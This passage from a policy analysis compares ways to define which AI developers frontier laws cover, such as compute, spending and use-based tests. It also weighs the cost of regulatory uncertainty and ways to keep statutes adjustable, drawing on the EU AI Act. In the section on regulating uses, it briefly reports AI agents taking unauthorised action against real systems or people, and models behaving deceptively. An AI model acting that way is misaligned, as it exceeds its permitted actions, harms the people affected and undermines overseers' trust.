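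Some dangers are not tied to a particular model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's agents. A duty that applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP could miss both. A rule that applies to companies also avoids arguments about whether an update is a new model. The developer could regularly report any major new abilities it had found, whatever it called the models.

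Companies would usually find this test easy to apply, since the firms at the frontier change much more slowly than their models do. But it still relies on definitions. The illustrative text counts work intended to produce reasoning "comparable to or surpassing" typical human thinking, so a company that spends $1.2 billion on AI, including $400 million on software that recommends videos, would have to decide whether the video software counts.

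A company could also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below the spending threshold. If a $20 million laboratory can make a model that helps with biological weapons, a rule for billion-dollar companies wouldn't cover it. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

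California's revenue test and the spending tiers in the FRONTIER Act already use part of this idea. Both still require a model above 10^26 operations, so a company that got excellent results from smaller models would not be covered, however much it spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a reasonable intermediate step.

### Regulating what people do with AI

Rules on uses need no threshold. If a hospital must check software before relying on its diagnoses, the check applies whether the software contains Grok-3, a distilled model or a twenty-year-old statistical formula. The AI Act was originally planned this way, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the compute thresholds added later as a significant shift away from a technology-neutral, context-based framework. Developers can experiment freely under such rules, and a company usually knows what it is using AI for,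 even if it doesn't know how much compute went into the model.

Rules on uses can leave many more companies uncertain than a frontier law, which may puzzle a few developers near its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar opportunities. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform uses an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement. Thousands of ordinary businesses would have faced this kind of uncertainty.

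Some frontier risks also arise before anyone uses a product. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. No customer was involved, so a rule for customers would not have applied. Even after release, a hospital is unlikely to detect that a model behaves deceptively. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system is able to do, so enforcement usually "waits on harm". That is tolerable for a biased hiring tool, because a court can compensate the applicant, but it is a poor way to deal with a pandemic.

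### Combining the tests

No single test handles all six models well, and every test has an easy way around it. Halden's planned model with 108 billion parameters passed the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 only because of the computation behind its artificial data. The European Commission doesn't count artificial data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Halden could therefore bring its total back below the threshold by publishing the data, without changing the model.

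When a law uses two tests, it matters a great deal whether a company must meet both or only one. If a law applies only to companies that pass both 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in yearly research spending, for example, a laboratory that spends $50 million a year never needs to count its operations. Few cases are borderline, because doubt arises only for companies that clearly pass one test and are close to the threshold on the other. But a company can escape the law by staying below either threshold, so a developer that spends $10 billion a year could stop each training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and rely on more computation when the model answers.

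If meeting either test is enough for the law to apply, evasion becomes much harder. To escape, that developer would have to cut its research spending by 90 percent, and it could hardly do that and stay at the frontier. The compute test would still cover a laboratory that spends $200 million a year and puts most of it into one enormous model. The drawback is more borderline cases, since a company may be close to either threshold. This seems acceptable for a class of a dozen or so large developers, because most of them would be far above the spending threshold and would know it.

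Neither version covers the distilled Qwen model if a small company makes it, and neither covers the protein designer if the law applies only to general-purpose models. Finding dangerous models of this kind requires testing their capabilities, and such tests are hard to write into a threshold that developers apply to themselves. Giving a regulator the power to designate individual models works better. When the European Commission designates a model for its equivalent capabilities or impact, the extra duties start only when the Commission informs the provider, so the provider cannot break them unknowingly.

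Capability tests can also make the compute count harder to game. If a developer understates its compute, its model will look suspiciously good for the amount reported. To avoid attention, the developer would also have to make the model do badly on public benchmarks, which would put off customers. The check would sometimes flag honest companies that had found a better way to train or had used distillation, and they would have to show the regulator their training records. This is a much smaller burden than the full duties of the upper tier, and the records would give the regulator early notice of the methods that were making its threshold out of date.

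## What regulatory uncertainty costs

Every threshold leaves some developers unsure whether it covers them, and industry groups often argue that this uncertainty deters investment. In 2025 the trade association CCIA Europe asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start that August, but the documents explaining them were unfinished, according to Digital Watch's *EU urged to pause AI act rollout*. The argument tends to conflate uncertainty about what a rule requires with the expense of complying with it. Clearer drafting can help with the uncertainty, but it doesn't make a rule that companies already understand less expensive to follow.

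### When waiting pays

Suppose Halden, the invented Rotterdam company, is considering spending €10 million, which it could not recover, to train a new model. Within a year the EU will decide whether certain duties cover models of this size. If they don't, the model will bring in €16 million over its life. If they do, compliance will cost €8 million. Halden thinks the two outcomes equally likely, and a year's delay would cost it €1 million in sales.

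| Profit in € million | Duties don't apply | Duties apply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| Wait, then train only if the duties don't apply | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |

Training now is profitable on average, but waiting is better because it lets Halden avoid the €2 million loss. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting. It depends on the investment being irreversible. If Halden could get its €10 million back after a bad decision, it would start at once.

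Suppose the EU announces that compliance will cost exactly €4 million, the average of the two outcomes. Halden expects a profit of €2 million and trains immediately. The expected cost is the same as before, so uncertainty alone caused the delay. If the EU instead announces a cost of exactly €8 million, Halden never trains the model because of the duties themselves. Narrowing the range of possible costs can also help. If Halden knew that compliance would cost either €2 million or €6 million, training now would still be worth €2 million on average, compared with €1.5 million for waiting.

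According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), greater uncertainty leads more firms across an economy to neither invest nor sell equipment. This slows the movement of resources to more productive firms.

A government can discourage firms from waiting by promising a stable policy, but the policy then responds less to new information. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a government wants a firm to make an investment that costs 6. The firm will earn 1 in each of two periods, plus a subsidy. Each unit of subsidy will cost the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and nobody knows which until the second period. The cheapest plan is to pay 8 if the unit cost is 1 and nothing if it is 2. This works if the government can pay only firms that invested at the start. If it can't tell when a firm invested, the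 firm does better to wait and invest only if the subsidy turns out to be 8. To prevent this, the government has to promise 5 if the unit cost is 1 and 3 if it is 2. The average subsidy is 4 under both plans, but the government's expected bill rises from 4 to 5.5. A fixed compute threshold involves a similar tradeoff, since it helps developers plan but can't respond to new evidence about which models are dangerous.

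Frontier developers probably have less reason to wait than Halden does. Halden would train at once if a year's delay cost it €3 million instead of €1 million, and a leading developer that stopped for a year could lose far more than that. Such a developer can also train the model as planned and withhold it from one market until the rules there are clearer, which costs less than delaying training.

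### Releases that came late or not at all

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines this response. It is the source of the figures in the British debate, that 11 percent of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The researchers compiled 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compared each with its American release, and used public sources to judge the reason for any delay.

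The researchers found 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

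Because the EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, the difference in their delays gives some evidence about the effects of uncertainty. GovAI suggests that the EU had more delays because its authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Only the delays caused by the slow explanation are clearly an effect of uncertainty, and the study can't show how much of the 4-point gap they account for.

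Some of the delays were also fairly mild. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model the same day American developers could. Delays became rarer over the period, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

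This evidence does not rule out harm from the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers caution that enforcement could create barriers later. Release records also omit any models that companies decided not to train.

Public explanations for particular delays also need careful reading. Apple says that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made for bringing its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains large platforms (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). If Apple's account is right, its difficulty was at least partly with what the law required, and not only with uncertainty about it. In Fortune (2025), the policy analyst Bill Echikson blamed delayed launches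 on an "inordinate amount of uncertainty", particularly about fines, but acknowledged that companies might also be making a political point. Most companies do eventually release their products in Europe. CEPA, a think tank, noted that Google, OpenAI and Apple had all done so after delays.

### Surveys and cost estimates

Surveys suggest larger effects, but many come from organisations that want lighter rules. The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. Six in ten of the European and British firms reported delayed access to frontier models, and 58 percent of the developers among them said that regulation had delayed their own launches. But 44 percent of the American developers also reported such delays, even though the United States had no comparable federal AI law (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules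 slow tech startups while US speeds ahead*). The 14-point difference is a better guide than the 58 percent figure to the effect of Europe's stricter rules, which include privacy and competition law as well as the AI Act.

The group also estimates that the average European or British firm loses between $109,000 and $375,000 a year, a figure that doesn't hold up. Most of it consists of savings that firms supposedly missed because AI models reached them late. The calculation starts with operating expenses of $1.75 million and multiplies them by four fractions:

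- 85 percent of firms save money by using AI;
- 60 percent face delays;
- 50 percent of the savings depend on the delayed models, by assumption;
- 70 percent of the lost savings remain after workarounds, also by assumption.

The product is about 18 percent of operating expenses, or $313,000 for a year's delay. But the calculation omits how much firms save. The median saving in the group's own survey was 8.9 percent of costs, and multiplying by that as well reduces the $313,000 to about $28,000.

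Companies that use AI rather than develop it also report legal doubt in surveys. In a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 53 percent of firms named legal obstacles and ambiguities as a hurdle, according to Euro Security's *German Bitkom*. DIHK (2026), the German chamber of commerce, found that nearly a third of companies saw legal uncertainty as a barrier to going digital, while 58 percent were short of time. It surveyed nearly 5,000 companies, a much larger sample than most (DIHK's *Digitalisierung im Fadenkreuz*). Boston Consulting Group found that more than half of German managers felt restricted by the legal situation on AI, but so did 44 percent worldwide (heise online's *Many rules, few benefits*). None of these results show what the companies would have invested under clearer rules.

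Estimates of compliance costs cover the duties themselves, mostly those for high-risk uses such as hiring software. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17 percent of a system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. Reports of the EU's own figures differ. Helzer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites the EU's impact assessment for an initial cost to small firms of €300,000 to €400,000. Whittaker, in the law-firm article *EU AI Act*, reports that the EU expected costs of €160,000 to €330,000. Neither range includes what a frontier developer spends on testing for dangerous capabilities or on protecting its models from theft.

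Academic summaries can make the evidence sound firmer than it is. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) refers to a growing body of studies and surveys linking uncertainty about the AI Act to hesitant investment. But Carey's criticism of systemic risk, one of the works it cites, is an argument about legal concepts and doesn't measure investment. The benefits of the new laws are no better measured. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the laws affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves.

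### What happened after the GDPR

Older laws have longer records, and the most studied is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Legislators passed it in April 2016 and authorities have enforced it since May 2018, so companies had two years to read it before it applied.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study of how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation affected funding for young companies. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and two colleagues analysed 97,717 investment deals in the United States and 24 EU countries from 2014 to 2019. They compared European ventures with American ones before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and separated the deals by the lead investor's location. After the law took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals,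 and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. The researchers put the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. Two of the four acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

European investors did not cut back by a statistically significant amount. If compliance costs alone had made European ventures bad investments, European investors should have cut back too. American investors, who presumably understood the new law less well, later returned in part and more often joined deals that Europeans led. This pattern suggests that uncertainty faded as investors learned about the law. But investment fell most in ventures that depended on data, which also had the most expensive duties, so the study does not separate the effect of uncertainty from that of compliance costs.

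A better-known result about apps is much less reliable. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps.

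Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then carried out its first large purge of outdated ones. Google Play lost 116,654 apps in a single day, weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, a natural comparison, had always removed old apps and had no similar drop. Europe also produced less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue, so it is hard to see why a European law would drive out a third of all apps.

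This reply greatly weakens the claim about apps that left. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because deleting old apps doesn't stop anyone from making more. Stricter review and changes to the store's search results may explain part of the fall in new apps. Kollnig and Binns accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that the fall in website visits after the GDPR was concentrated among smaller sites and those offering entertainment or pleasure. The losses kept growing during the first wave of enforcement, long after the compliance deadline. If AI developers respond in the same way, the Commission's first fines may affect them more than the start of the duties in August 2025 did.

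### Uncertainty without a statute

Companies can also face uncertainty when a country has no law. Britain, for example, has repeatedly delayed its promised bill. In Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap*, Mark Pestridge of the data centre company Telehouse Europe says that many boards are pausing large projects until they know how the British, EU and American approaches will diverge. Halden waited for the same reason. However, Pestridge is only one executive, and he is describing decisions made by other companies' boards. In the same article, the public-affairs adviser Fraser Raleigh says that Britain's reliance on existing regulators has not held back adoption.

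Leca argues in *Flexible or fragmented?* that British firms working in several sectors must follow different definitions and guidance from each regulator, and that small firms may learn of an expectation only when a regulator applies it. This is plausible, but she offers no data, and she writes for a public-affairs firm whose clients pay for help with such problems. Her complaint also mostly concerns companies that use AI in banking or health care. A law confined to frontier models would do little for these companies. It might do little even for British model developers, whose biggest uncertainty, according to the venture capital firm Balderton, is whether they may train on copyrighted work.

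*Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, found that participants named both the lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing regulation as major obstacles. Drug companies were especially cautious about products that existing rules only partly fitted.

Governments can also intervene without a law specific to frontier AI. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of Mythos in 2026. GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier models more than regulation does. A law with a published threshold and a notice period would at least have let developers plan for their duties.

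Some developers have asked for binding rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. She observes that the EU had already put much of this into law. Such requests are weak evidence that rules do not harm investment, because a large developer can easily afford evaluators and may want its rivals to pay for them too. The request for a waiver is stronger evidence that uncertainty does harm, because competition law was written without AI safety in mind and companies that agreed to slow down together could not be sure it was legal.

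Passing a statute doesn't end the uncertainty if legislators keep changing its dates. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gave itself more time. The delay helped companies that had done nothing. Those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent the money more than a year early, and more of them may wait before preparing for the next deadline.

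### Who pays

The dozen or so developers far above the thresholds are mainly unsure about their duties, and they can afford lawyers and evaluations that may prove unnecessary. For a company with $500 million in revenue, an unnecessary $5 million compliance programme would cost 1 percent of revenue. If Halden has €3 million in revenue, a €400,000 bill would cost it 13 percent of revenue.

Small firms may also face costs because they wrongly think a law covers them. While the AI Act was still a draft, KI-Verband, the German AI association, reported that 45 percent of start-ups in a survey would consider their product general-purpose AI. Sixteen percent were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Whittaker notes that the survey covered just over 100 start-ups and 15 venture capital firms, and people often consider moves they never make. Under the final Act, a start-up that only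 builds a product on someone else's model does not become a model provider. But a start-up that fears it is covered can still spend money on legal advice, or lose an investor who does not want to find out whether the law applies. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP largely removes this problem, because a start-up knows without legal advice that it has not trained a model on that scale.

Companies that build on other developers' models have the least control over the effects of regulatory uncertainty. If a developer withholds a model from Europe because it is unsure about the law, its European customers lose access, even if they have no legal duties themselves. They also cannot resolve the developer's uncertainty by asking a regulator. GovAI's figures suggest that such withholding was becoming less common before enforcement of the AI Act began. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for the months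 since.

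## How a statute can be kept adjustable

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, two years after it became law, largely because technical standards that companies needed were late. Amending a statute is slow, and companies cannot be sure of the outcome until the final vote. If legislators expect a detail to become outdated, they can avoid some of this delay and uncertainty by putting it somewhere easier to change. The table compares eight ways to do so.

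| Device | Example | Speed so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in secondary legislation | EU and South Korean compute thresholds | South Korea amended other parts of its decree in two months; the EU has not moved 10^25 | Companies get less warning of a change |
| Rebuttable presumption | The EU's upper tier | The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision | A company must prepare for duties it may escape |
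| Code of practice | EU duties for general-purpose models | Ten weeks late | Following it does not guarantee compliance |
| Technical standard | EU rules for high-risk AI | Late enough to help delay the rules by 16 months | Companies cannot finish planning without it |
| Scheduled review | California's definitions | First recommendations due by January 2027 | A review may change nothing |
| Expiry date | The Commission's power to amend the Act | August 2029, unless renewed | Companies may not know what comes next |
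| Regulatory sandbox | EU, for AI systems | Deadline moved from August 2026 to August 2027 | It helps one company at a time |
| Broad duty filled in by a regulator | Proposed in Britain | Untried for frontier AI there | Companies learn its content late |

### Changing the number

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, either body then has three months to object and can extend this by three more. A new threshold could therefore apply within about half a year of its adoption.

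The Commission has had this power since August 2024 but has not used it to change the threshold, so the procedure is not the obstacle. The AI Office does not seem short of information either. According to Uuk, the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The Commission still has to choose between the higher threshold that some governments want and the lower one that a safety argument supports, and it has no deadline for doing so.

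A statute can set dates for its own review, as California's does every year. The AI Act also has a review calendar, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must reconsider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but the calendar does not include the compute threshold. The first general evaluation of the whole Act is due in August 2029. If training compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year, the largest runs will by then use about 1,600 times as much as when the Act became law. Requiring the Commission to publish a yearly decision on the threshold, with reasons even if it makes no change, would take little work and give developers more information than they would have without a decision.

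Expiry dates put more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends if they do nothing. The Commission's power to issue delegated acts on the threshold lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so legislators need not act to keep it. The three-year ban on state laws in the American draft of June 2026 would have ended even if Congress had not agreed on a replacement. An expiry date on the frontier duties themselves would be riskier, since a deadlocked legislature could let them lapse unintentionally.

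### Exceptions for single companies

A rebuttable presumption lets a regulator correct a bad threshold one model at a time. Under the AI Act, a provider contests the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the Act sets no deadline for the reply. Only providers whose models the Commission designated itself have an express right to ask for a reassessment later. If a model passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and is now far behind the frontier, its provider can still ask the Commission to reassess it, but the Act has no procedure for that request.

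The Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper tier, but it doesn't have to explain why it excluded other models. A short public summary of each successful rebuttal would help the next company judge its chances, and could leave out trade secrets.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product before selling it, under an authority's supervision and following a plan the two have agreed on. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes to others. The company can also get a report on the tests to use as evidence of compliance. Other companies can read that report only if the company and the authority both agree to publish it.

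The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox for products whose maker built the underlying model. Halden, the invented Rotterdam company, might use it for a chatbot that runs on Halden's own model. But sandboxes are for testing AI systems, so it is unclear whether the protection from fines would extend to Halden's duties as a model provider, such as having a copyright policy. A frontier developer would probably gain even less, since its most important duties concern the model.

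### The code of practice

The AI Act requires providers in the upper tier to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but leaves most of the method to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act let the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to help draft the code, and let academics, civil society groups and companies that build on the models support the work. Independent experts wrote the text in three separately authored chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, and the safety and security chapter is for the upper tier.

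The Act required the code by 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, and the duties it explains began on 2 August. The Commission formally confirmed it as a compliance tool on 1 August (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Companies therefore had the final text for 23 days before the duties began, and the confirmation for one day. If the code had not been ready by 2 August, or had been inadequate, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules, which gave developers a good reason to help produce a code they could accept.

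Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms signatures, has 21 companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

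Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the AI Act (quoted in the forum thread *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*). Meta did sign a separate code in 2026 on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

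Kaplan is partly right to complain about uncertainty, even though the code is meant to reduce it. Commitment 8 of the code requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) sets out how to interpret this, with a detailed checklist. A provider deciding who should be in charge of a risk now has the Act, the code and a report on the code to consult. Kaplan's complaint about the code's scope is weaker, since a company that thinks a measure goes too far can decline to sign the code and propose its own measure.

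Signing the code of practice gives a company a ready-made way to show that it complies, so it doesn't have to design its own and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen promised signatories "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. According to Bertuzzi's report, they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which coordinates on guidance and first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). The taskforce probably makes the code more predictable for its members. It also gives them a regular chance to influence how their regulator interprets the code, which the companies' critics do not have.

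The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. The accusation has some merit, because companies that refuse may face larger fines. Meta refused, and GovAI's figures show no delay to its EU releases in early 2026. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone then, so refusing may still prove expensive.

Companies that sign the code can still face questions from the regulator. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents, although both have signed it.

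The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal procedure and give it "general validity" across the EU, which could have made the code firmer. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate. The European Union explained the change by pointing out that codes have limited legal effect and carry no presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities do not have to assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The AI Office can revise such a code fairly easily, but a company gets less protection from following it. Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

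### Standards that came too late

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. Late standards therefore matter a great deal for high-risk AI, such as hiring software. The Act requires that software to be suitably accurate, but a developer needs a standard to know which tests to run and what results are good enough.

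Some manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI may assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards, or official specifications in their place, that cover every requirement. Without these, they would need an outside body to assess the products, and the member states were also late in setting up the system for approving such bodies.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The final regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's remaining duties were due to begin. It changed the timetable as follows.

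| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

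For eight months, a company that sold hiring software had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that would probably be postponed.

Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date leaves those demands in place. The Omnibus did make some real changes by narrowing the definition of a safety component, moving most rules on AI in machinery into separate legislation, and simplifying documentation for small and mid-sized companies. But she is right about the demands on high-risk systems, which matter most to her. A hiring tool will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

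The EU officially argues that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification, because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. It also maintains that the amendments do not reduce protection. In her State of the Union speech, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen put the combined savings from the EU's 12 omnibus proposals at about €17 billion a year, according to Scott (2026), in *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*. That total gives little indication of this one's share.

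The argument about standards is much better, since few people would want to fine a company for failing to meet standards that had not been written. But the delay will be worthwhile only if the standards are ready by December 2027. The request that the Commission ensure this is in a recital of the regulation, so it is not binding. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

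The duties for general-purpose models began on time, probably in part because the code of practice could stand in for standards that did not exist. It also helped that these duties apply to far fewer companies and that the Commission could not enforce them with fines for the first year.

A law that depends on standards could avoid a second postponement by starting its duties 12 months after the standards are published, with a final date in case they never are. Companies would not know the exact starting date at first, but they would know how long they would have to prepare once the standards were finished. Without a final date, the industry experts who help write the standards could postpone the law by working slowly.

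### What a company can rely on

The easier a rule is to change, the less a company can rely on it. Developers can plan around a threshold in a statute because changing it takes a legislative vote, but the need for a vote can also keep a bad threshold in force for years. Legislators can reduce this trade-off by limiting when and how a rule may change.

The simplest limit on changing a threshold is a notice period. South Korea's two months could let a threshold change during a training run. Even 180 days, the minimum in the American FRONTIER Act, might not prevent that, because a developer can fix a model's size in January and still be training it in September. Applying the threshold in force on the day training starts would help. But runs already under way would then keep the old threshold even if the regulator lowered it in response to a new danger, so the regulator would still need the power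 to designate an individual model immediately.

Legislators can also publish future thresholds years in advance. For example, a law could set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for training runs that start in 2027 and multiply it by four each January, close to the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured. If the largest run of 2027 takes 10^27 FLOP, that year's threshold would be one-tenth of the compute used in that run.

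| Year | Published threshold (FLOP) | Largest run if compute grows 4.4-fold a year | Largest run if compute only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 8.5 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 2031 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^28 |

Halden now plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The law covers the model if the run starts in October 2027, but not if it starts in January 2028. Halden can work this out years ahead and decide whether complying with the duties would be worse than waiting three months. Some developers would wait just to avoid the duties, so it would be better to raise the threshold by about 12 percent a month, which also quadruples it over a year.

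The schedule works well if compute grows as expected. The threshold is a tenth of the largest run in 2027 and still about a fifteenth of the largest run in 2031. But if compute only doubles each year, the threshold overtakes the largest run in 2031 and the law covers no new models.

Better algorithms cause problems in both cases. On Epoch AI's lowest estimate, developers need 1.8 times less compute each year for the same performance, so one operation in 2031 would do the work of about 10 in 2027. The threshold rises 256-fold over the same period. A model trained with just under the 2031 threshold could therefore match one trained in 2027 with nearly 2,700 times that year's threshold. A rising schedule suits a law meant to follow the frontier, but it is a bad way to track a fixed level of danger.

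A threshold based on the training runs developers report would adjust automatically. If each year's threshold were a tenth of the largest run reported in the previous year, the 2031 threshold in the slow case would be 8 × 10^26, and the largest run that year would be 20 times as big. However, Halden would learn each year's threshold only when the previous year ended. One company's enormous run could also raise the threshold above all its rivals' runs, although using the fifth-largest run instead would mostly prevent that.

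A published schedule with some room for correction seems better. The regulator could change a threshold only with a year's notice, and only to between half and double the published figure. In the slow case, halving the 2031 threshold to 1.3 × 10^28 would bring the largest run back within the law's scope. Developers could plan for the whole range, and legislators would have to act only if the forecast were badly wrong.

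If a threshold falls, the law must also deal with models that are already on the market. The AI Act uses two methods. High-risk systems released before their rules begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, and a single unit sold before that date exempts all later units of the same design. This is predictable, but it rewards companies for rushing products out. General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The second method suits frontier models better, because many will be out of date after two years and a dangerous one does not stay exempt permanently.

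### Who should hold the power

Rules that can be changed without a new statute can also be changed without the vote a statute requires. Critics object that elected legislators should decide who must obey a law and what it requires, and that a minister with wide powers can change either after private lobbying. Britain's October amendment to the cyber security bill is open to this objection because it lets ministers write the rules on inspecting and testing AI models later.

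The usual objection to putting technical detail in a statute is that parliaments cannot keep up with it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, recommended keeping most thresholds, evaluation methods and rules on access to models out of primary legislation, because research on how to test models was still immature. It proposed that competent, well-funded authorities settle these details in stages, and that the government give a clear timeline for later legislation so developers would know when to expect more rules.

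Legislatures can delegate and still keep some control. The European Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time. They cannot amend the act, so they may have to choose between a mediocre new threshold and an existing one they like even less. EU law also confines delegated acts to the "non-essential elements" of a statute, so the Commission may change the 10^25 threshold but not the principle that the upper tier is for models with high-impact capabilities.

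Another reply is that refusing to delegate often moves decisions somewhere with less scrutiny. The Commission's guidelines contain both the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models and the one-third rule for companies that modify them. The Parliament can block a delegated act but has no comparable power over guidelines. A court can disregard guidelines, but few small companies will go to court. Putting those figures in a delegated act would have given legislators more control over them.

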